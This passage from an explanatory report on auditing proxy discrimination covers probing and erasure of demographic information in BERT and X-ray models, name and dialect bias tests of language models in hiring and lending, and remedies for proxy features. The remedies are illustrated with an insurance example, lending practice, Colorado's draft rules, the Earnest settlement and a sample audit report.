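The analyst then trains another probe on what remains and removes its direction too, repeating until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. The rest of the model then runs on the altered representation.

Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT, an early language model that predicts words. The same logic applies to race or sex. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

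| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases much more often than guessing would, but removing that information did not reduce word accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. But when the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions.

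The last column is a control, since deleting any part of a representation may do damage. A second control restores the correct value of the property and retrains the later layers. Word accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, but only to 74% for the grammatical relations between words, so removing those relations must have also destroyed other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer removal methods are more precise.

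Removal tests whether a model needs the information. To test whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour, an analyst can copy the relevant part of one input's representation into another's and check whether the output changes to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this technique, called activation patching.

### Removal tests on X-ray models

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used six existing networks to compute representations of 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They removed one of 24 patient characteristics at a time from the representations, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

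| Characteristic | AUC for reading it out | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read out than race, but removing it did twelve times as much damage. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the findings explained about half of the variation in damage. Removing race barely changed the performance gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

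These results are good evidence that a simple classifier can do without the race information that linear methods remove. They are weaker evidence about a model already in use, because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, which could then switch to other information. The same problem arises when an auditor drops a column and refits. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a small neural network could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91.

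AUC can also miss a proxy effect, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. In the example with w = −0.5, everyone in group 1 loses 0.5 points. Their order does not change, so the AUC within the group stays the same, but more of them fall below the cut-off.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured how often a model calls ill patients healthy, which would detect such a shift. They erased linear information about sex, race and age together from the representations of two networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and trained new classifiers. Before erasure, the classifiers called ill patients under 40 healthy more often than those in the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The Black–white gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, though that change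 could be due to chance, and hardly changed with RAD-DINO.

So demographic information can matter even when removing it barely affects AUC. But Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once, so the narrower age gap may not be due to erasing age alone. Erasure also reduced overall AUC by 0.01 to 0.02, and BiomedCLIP went from missing illness less often in patients aged 80 and over to missing it more often. Age is a risk factor for many diseases, so erasing it discards its direct effect along with any proxy effect.

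A hospital can also alter the images before training. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs. On data from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the diagnostic network fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while its diagnostic AUC barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On the original hospital's data, cropping did not make race harder to predict. The lower AUC for race does not show that the network had been using race, though Sutariya and Petersen describe cropping as a way to reduce the risk of racial bias.

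### Changing names in hiring and lending

With text, an auditor can often change the input directly. A common test is to give a language model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. Names suit this test better than postcodes because a name has no plausible direct effect on job performance. If a model's outputs consistently favor one group of names, the names are probably acting as a proxy for race.

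In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to invite candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and six showed no significant gap after correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

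An average gap can hide how often a name matters. The model with the largest gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some may come from particular names rather than race. An auditor could estimate how many by also comparing pairs of names from the same group.

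Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated the attributes instead of implying them through names. Across 177 occupations, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. This training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large in the ten models compared before and after it. But the weight on qualifications also grew to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier size, so much of the increase came from models responding more strongly to everything in the profile.

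Not every study finds an effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons stayed significant after correction. Switching the model between rating and ranking applications made about as much difference as changing the names.

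In lending, names can affect how models review an applicant's paperwork before the loan decision. *MortarBench* (2026) gave seven models mortgage documents and asked which deposits could have come from abroad. The models flagged 74.0% of transfers from people with non-English names and 15.7% of those from people with English names. The study does not show how many applicants would lose a loan, but a lender that investigates flagged deposits would burden some groups more than others.

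### Dialect

A model may treat people differently when their group is implied instead of stated. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked them to describe the writers. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race explicitly, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The difference was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models at the time, which developers had trained with human feedback.

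More recent models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone (by an average of 0.774 on the study's scale) and their writers as less educated (0.688) and less hireable (0.305). The difference in hireability was significant for 14 models. The models were rating short texts, not making hiring decisions, but an employer whose model passes a name test still cannot assume that it treats dialects equally.

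### What else changes with a name or a dialect

A name can suggest a person's age, social class or country of origin as well as their race. Rewriting a text in another dialect may also change its formality, its length or how common its words are in the model's training data. A difference in output could come from any of these.

Gao and colleagues kept education, work history, age and gender the same within each pair. They also drew names from long lists so that no single name could determine the result. Wang and colleagues stated the attribute outright, which avoids the side effects of names, but a model may respond differently to an explicit statement than to a hint.

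*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested dialect with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning. Models rated the tweets separately or side by side, with the dialect labelled or unlabelled. This separates the effect of the label from that of the language, and shows how much the result depends on the comparison. It found that models showed more bias when they compared the tweets directly.

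Another approach is to add language varieties that differ in only some of the relevant ways. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared models' housing-related judgements about speakers of Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both Nigerian varieties are associated with Black speakers, but the standard one has more prestige. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models' bias depends on both racial identity and prestige. Comparing only the two American varieties would not have separated these effects.

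None of these controls produces the text the same person would have written if they belonged to another group. Weerts and colleagues think such counterfactuals are hard to construct for writing style, but they expect an auditor could detect a model that marks down résumés containing the word "women's", because that word is easy to change.

### Editing a language model's activations

An auditor with access to the model can change its internal numbers, called activations, instead of the text. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to run the model on inputs from two groups and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The resulting vector represents the difference between the groups. The auditor can add this vector to the activations or remove it from them, and check whether the model's decisions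 change.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) built such a vector for expertise. Adding or subtracting it changed hiring rates in every model tested, which shows that the decisions depend on this part of the representation. This result alone does not show that a candidate's race or sex affects the decision through perceived expertise. Showing that would also require changing the name, holding the expertise component fixed, and measuring how much of the difference in decisions disappears. According to the study, tests of behaviour often underestimate the distinctions that models encode, but a distinction that never changes a decision has the capacity to act as a proxy and no influence on the outcome.

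Wang and colleagues measured internal changes without making any edits. In one model's final layer, instruction training shifted the contributions of race and gender in favour of Black and female candidates, and shifted the contribution of disability slightly against disabled candidates. These shifts match the hiring results, but they are weaker evidence about causes than an edit would be.

### Can a general-purpose model be blind?

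*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers cannot make a general-purpose language model unaware of protected attributes. A lender can delete a gender column from a table, but language models learn from huge collections of text where such attributes appear throughout, often only implied. The paper cites research showing that models can guess personal characteristics from people's Reddit posts.

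Removing protected attributes would also damage the text. In one example sentence, a woman called Alice finds a trip to South America easy because of her childhood in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her national origin, but it also removes the hint that she visited Brazil and spoke the language. In Spanish or German, removing gender could require new vocabulary. Even if a developer did all this, outsiders could not verify it without documentation of the training data, which developers of leading models do not provide.

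The argument convincingly shows that a model can use protected attributes, but not that it must use them in any particular decision. A model can contain information about gender and still make the same decision when an applicant's gender changes. An employer or lender can test the model on the one task they use it for, instead of trying to make it blind to protected attributes. Anthis and colleagues themselves regard evaluation in specific contexts as tractable.

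That reply works only if the test resembles the real task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that adding details such as a company's culture or a limit on how many candidates to select brought back race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that seemed fair in simpler tests. Removing names may not be enough, since *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine models in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity. An employer would need to test its actual prompt and documents, vary more than the name, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

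## Deciding what to do with a feature found to be a proxy

Once the insurer in case III knows that a proxy effect accounts for 12 of the 42 difference in price between its postcodes, it has to decide how to set prices. It can keep postcode and justify using it, drop it, measure the underlying cause, fit the model with the group included and neutralise the group's effect afterwards, or alter the postcode data.

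| Choice in case III | Price difference between areas | Proxy effect | Group gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep postcode | 42 | 12 | 25.2 | 64 |
| Drop postcode, with no substitute in the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 505 |
| Drop postcode but keep school district | 33.6 | 13.6 | 16.1 | 223 |
| Add mileage to the model | 30 | 0 | 38 | lowest |
| Fit with the group, then neutralise it | 30 | 0 | 18 | 100 |
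| Record the wrong postcode for a random 20% of customers | 25.2 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 346 |

The error is the difference between a customer's price and the expected loss for their postcode and group. No choice is best in every column.

### Keeping the feature with a justification

Keeping postcode doesn't reduce accuracy and requires no new data, but the insurer has to defend the decision. American lenders usually do this in a memo to the regulator. According to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, the memo describes the model, lists its variables and test results, and explains why the lender rejected any fairer alternative it found. Some lenders justify a disparity by citing the profit they would otherwise lose or by pointing out that the whole industry uses the same variables. A lawyer at one firm saw little value in statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data.

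None of these arguments explains why the feature predicts the outcome. A stronger memo for case III would show that, among customers of the same group, losses differ by 30 between the postcodes, and then give a reason for leaving the other 12 in the price.

One institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers the model low-risk if the predicted difference between groups is no larger than the historical one. All three insurers would pass this test, because the groups' average prices differ by 30, 18 and 25.2 in cases I, II and III, while their actual losses differ by 30, 50 and 38. The insurer in case II passes easily, although its whole price difference is a proxy effect.

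### Dropping the feature

When an analyst drops a feature and refits the model, the weight of any correlated feature absorbs part of the dropped feature's effect. In a linear model with two features, the omitted-variable formula shows that the remaining feature's weight changes by the dropped feature's original weight times the slope from regressing the dropped feature on the remaining one.

Suppose the insurer also knows each customer's school district, which matches the postcode for 90% of customers and has no effect of its own on losses. While postcode is in the model, the district has a weight of zero. If the insurer removes postcode, the district's weight becomes 42 × 0.8 = 33.6.

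Dropping postcode more than triples the error and slightly raises the proxy effect, from 12 to 13.6. District predicts a customer's group less well than postcode did, but the group now makes a bigger difference to expected losses because it also helps predict which postcode the customer lives in. Within a district, the groups' expected losses differ by 28.4 instead of 20.

Dropping features one at a time is the main remedy in American lending. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that this "tends to be as far as companies go". Most of the people they interviewed thought complex models needed newer methods. A model with hundreds of inputs is likely to contain many substitutes for any one of them, so an analyst who drops a feature should repeat the proxy measurements on the refitted model.

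### Measuring the cause instead

The insurer could replace postcode with a more direct measure of risk, but that measure may be just as strong a proxy. Suppose flooding explains the 30 that both groups lose in postcode 1, and the insurer replaces postcode with a flood map with the same boundary. Flood risk then predicts the group exactly as well as postcode did, and its weight is also 42.

To remove the proxy effect, the insurer has to measure the reason the groups differ. If that reason is mileage, adding it to the model lowers the weight on postcode to 30 and makes prices more accurate. But the gap between the groups grows from 25.2 to 38, because members of group 1 now pay the full cost of their extra driving.

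A direct measure may itself reflect discrimination. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a lender that uses salary to set interest rates, where salary depends on both skill and race. They suggest modelling salary first, removing the influence of race, and using the corrected salary to set the rate. To do this, the lender would need data on skills or an employer willing to supply the corrected salary.

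### Fitting with the attribute and neutralising it

The corrected price removes the proxy effect without new measurements of risk, but the training data must record each person's group. Grabowicz and colleagues arrive at the same averaging formula from a different goal, removing the protected attribute's influence while preserving that of the other features.

They contrast it with fairness training, in which an algorithm looks for the most accurate model that also meets a condition such as equal approval rates. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended only on a feature X₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. Another feature, X₁, had no effect on the outcome. As they raised the correlation between X₁ and the attribute, several fairness-trained models relied more and more on X₁.

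Requiring a linear score to be uncorrelated with the group can give weight to an irrelevant feature. Suppose the outcome equals X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are unrelated to each other but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the group. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, the most accurate linear score that is uncorrelated with the group is 0.5X₂ − 0.5X₁. X₁ gets a negative weight because it cancels the correlation that X₂ brings in. Similarly, a hiring model might score applicants with long hair higher to offset men's greater programming experience, which would hurt women with short hair. Grabowicz and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned of this problem.

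The researchers also compared the methods on the COMPAS, German credit and Adult data. Most of the fairness-trained models had smaller gaps between groups than the averaging method did. But they were less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one feature closely correlated with it. Someone whose goal is equal outcomes might still prefer these models. The experiments used only logistic regression, and the researchers had strengthened the racial bias in the COMPAS data to make the results clearer.

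Many American lenders avoid any method that uses protected attributes in training, because they fear that this would count as disparate treatment. Several people told Black and colleagues that the staff who build models may not see applicants' race or even the results of the fairness tests. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but could not find out what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, so that they can't work out the group data by trial and error. Some lenders do allow group data for choosing among finished models.

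Correcting the prices also makes them match each group's losses less closely. In case III, the attribute-blind prices undercharge group 1 by 6.4 on average and overcharge group 0 by the same amount. With the corrected prices, both figures rise to 10 because postcode no longer captures any of the difference between the groups.

Goel (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American financial technology company and found that loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than other loans. The company's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but the lender would then be using protected attributes openly. Neutralising the attributes afterwards would bring back similar errors.

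### Adjusting the feature

Sharma proposes altering a feature so that it reveals less about the group but remains useful. A simple example is to cap the length of credit history, so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants. The general method works as follows:

1. The analyst runs Sharma's test for revealing values and separates the flagged feature, X, from the features that pass, W.
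2. The analyst chooses a flexible function g, such as a neural network, that takes a person's other features and returns a correction. The adjusted feature is X + g(W).
3. The analyst measures the highest group share in any region of the adjusted feature. This figure jumps when a person crosses from one region to another, which makes training difficult, so the analyst spreads each person over neighbouring regions and uses a smooth approximation to the maximum, M.
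4. The analyst trains g to minimise M² + λ × (average squared correction). A small λ allows larger corrections.
5. The analyst tests the adjusted feature on new records, then checks how much accuracy it adds to a model that contains only W.

The analyst needs to know people's groups for the training and testing, but not when the finished model scores a new applicant.

In Californian census data, a low level of education revealed membership of the category "some other race". Sharma removed education from a model that uses these data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887.

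| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | Share of the AUC gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 100% |
| Neural-network adjuster, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 89% |
| Neural-network adjuster, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 77% |
| Neural-network adjuster, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 51% |
| Moderate random noise | 26% | 11% |
| Removed | 11% | 0% |

The threshold was 28%, so all three adjusted versions passed. With λ = 1, the network barely changed the feature, which still failed. Random noise destroyed much more of the useful information for a given reduction in the group share. An adjuster built from decision trees performed similarly to the neural network.

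The correction is calculated from the other features, W, which the final model also receives. The model can therefore calculate g(W), subtract it from the adjusted feature, and recover the original feature exactly, so the inputs together reveal as much about the group as before. A model may not learn to undo the correction fully, but some of the accuracy it keeps could come from undoing part of it. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still jointly reveal the group, and relies on separate tests for disparate impact to catch this. An analyst who uses the adjuster should therefore test the final set of inputs jointly.

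The adjuster also targets capacity, which isn't the same as the proxy effect. In the last row of the first table, recording the wrong postcode for a fifth of customers lowers group 1's share of postcode 1 from 80% to 68%, but the proxy effect stays at about 12. As with the school district, less accurate location data makes the group more informative about where people live. Sharma's adjuster is more selective than random errors, but a lower group share does not by itself show that it has reduced the proxy effect. If postcode is the only input, the adjuster cannot help, because it has no other features to calculate a correction from.

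Sharma notes that the law is unsettled on whether lenders may use group data this way during development. Altering a feature to help a group could also raise a question of intent under the 2026 credit rule.

### How lenders set thresholds

Lenders often sort features into the red, yellow and green lists that Black and colleagues describe to decide which ones need attention. Features on the red list are barred from models, those on the yellow list need further analysis, and those on the green list have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Reviewers check a feature's correlation with protected attributes and also judge whether it is a plausible sign of creditworthiness.

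For high-risk models, lenders also measure the group gap by comparing groups' approval rates or average scores. Neither step measures the proxy effect, and federal regulators have set no numerical thresholds for either.

Lenders must also decide how much accuracy they will give up for a fairer model. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed accepted a loss of 1–2%, while others reported that their firms accepted none. In Sharma's Californian example, removing education lowers the AUC by about 1%, so lenders that tolerate a 1–2% loss could remove it, while those that tolerate none would reject even the adjusted versions. Two interviewees thought zero tolerance was inconsistent, and one pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The sample did not include smaller institutions or state regulators.

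### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado has come closer than most regulators to writing a test for individual features. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, and leaves the details to the insurance commissioner.

In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a test for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses and check for racial gaps in approvals and premiums, controlling for factors such as age, sex and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would lead to a second stage. In that stage, the insurer would model its approvals or premiums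 using all its variables, once without estimated race and once with it. If adding estimated race changed the weight on any outside data source, that source would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft.

The second stage resembles re-estimation, but it uses the insurer's decisions instead of customers' losses, so it can miss the proxy effect entirely. In cases I, II and III, group 1 pays 12%, 7% and 10% more than the average customer, so all three insurers would reach the second stage. Each price depends only on postcode, so adding the group to a regression that predicts prices leaves the weight on postcode at 50, 30 and 42, and all three insurers pass. In a regression that predicts losses, adding the group would lower that weight by 0, 30 and 12.

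Real premiums rarely fit a regression exactly, so adding race would usually shift the weights a little. The draft sets no minimum size for the shift, so a harmless feature could fail because of a trivial change while a pure proxy passes.

Colorado had not adopted any such test by 10 June 2026, when the regulator reissued a bulletin on the subject. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that life, car and health insurers need not describe quantitative testing in their annual reports until the state adopts standards. The rest of the state's rules on governance and risk management still apply. Those rules originally covered only life insurance, but the state extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

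### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims under Massachusetts law, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). One of the disputed features was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. Earnest used it until September 2017 to score applicants refinancing student loans.

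In the settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked the effect of certain inputs. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit to breaking the law.

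The published allegations concern the group gap. They don't cover whether the default rate of a borrower's college would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race, so the proxy effect remains unknown. Earnest agreed to stop using both the default rate and the college's rank, which makes it harder for one school variable to replace the other. Other inputs, such as type of degree, could still replace them.

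The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from the earlier lending programme. A lender that drops a feature but trains its next model on old decisions can carry over the feature's influence. Training on repayment data instead avoids this problem, but lenders observe repayment only for people who received loans.

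Part of the case rested on the federal credit statute, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer interprets as covering disparate impact. A lender that keeps a feature because federal enforcement has weakened still has to consider how states will apply their own laws.

### What an auditor needs to see

A company under audit can influence the result if it controls what the auditor measures. It might supply a model that differs from the one it uses, or choose an explanation method that makes a feature look harmless. Grabowicz and colleagues cite research showing that a model can be built so that Shapley values show no influence from a protected attribute that does affect its output. Feature attributions are therefore weak evidence when the company produces them.

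Even an honest company may have several explanations to choose from. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use German credit data in which all the applicants who are single and want to buy a car are men. One model could approve all single car buyers, while another could approve them only if they are men. Both would make the same decision about everyone in the data, but if an auditor changed a single car buyer's recorded sex from male to female, only the second model would change its decision. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of models exists whenever one feature can reveal the protected attribute with certainty in some context. They propose also counting an explanation as proxy discrimination if it applies only to people who share the same protected characteristic.

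To guard against these problems, an auditor needs access to the deployed model and the freedom to choose which records to test. The auditor also needs a log of past applications and decisions, to check that the model supplied for the audit reproduces those decisions. These are enough to measure a feature's influence on the model's decisions. Measuring the proxy effect also requires outcomes and group membership for the same people, and judging intent requires the company's records of why it chose each feature.

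The Earnest settlement is a practical template for much of this. Earnest must keep an inventory of its lending models with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used the prediction, the decision, the price and any repayment history. The state can request the underlying data. The required records do not include applicants' race, so an auditor would probably have to impute it.

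### A completed report for case III

The template below assumes the insurer has 62,500 policies and losses have a standard deviation of 500 around their expected value. The ranges are 95% intervals, and an insurer could reasonably make the decision at the end.

| Item | Entry for case III |
|---|---|
| Question | How much of postcode's effect on price exists because postcode reveals group membership? |
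| Model and access | Attribute-blind pricing model with postcode as its only input. The auditor queried the deployed version and reproduced past prices. |
| Data | 62,500 policies with recorded group membership and losses; no imputation |
| Capacity | Group 1 makes up 80% of postcode 1 and 20% of postcode 0; correlation 0.6 |
| Influence | Prices are 104 and 146, a difference of 42 |
| Group gap | 25.2 |
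| Overlap | 12,500 customers live outside their group's usual postcode |
| Direct effect | 30 (20 to 40) |
| Proxy effect | 12 (6 to 18), or 29% of the influence |
| Checks | The effect of postcode is the same in both groups, so the order of the split does not matter. Predicted and actual losses agree for each group in each postcode. |
| Causal assumption | Address does not affect group membership. If it does, moving to postcode 1 raises expected losses by 42, not 30. |
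| Possible missing cause | Mileage. At 10 per 1,000 kilometres, an extra 2,000 kilometres a year in group 1 would explain the whole difference between the groups. |
| Quality of the outcome | Paid claims; the auditor has not checked whether both groups report losses equally often |
| Legal questions | No record suggests that anyone chose postcode to disadvantage group 1. Counsel must confirm that the insurer may use group data in training. |
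| Options rejected | Dropping postcode raises the mean squared error from 64 to 505. Using school district instead leaves a proxy effect of 13.6. |
| Decision | Refit with the group, neutralise it, and charge 110 and 140 |
| Cost of the decision | The error rises from 64 to 100. Group 0's average overcharge rises from 6.4 to 10. |
| Remaining gap | 18, from the higher losses in postcode 1 |
| Next steps | Survey customers' mileage. Repeat the measurements every year and whenever the model changes. |
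| Responsible person | Name, date and signature |
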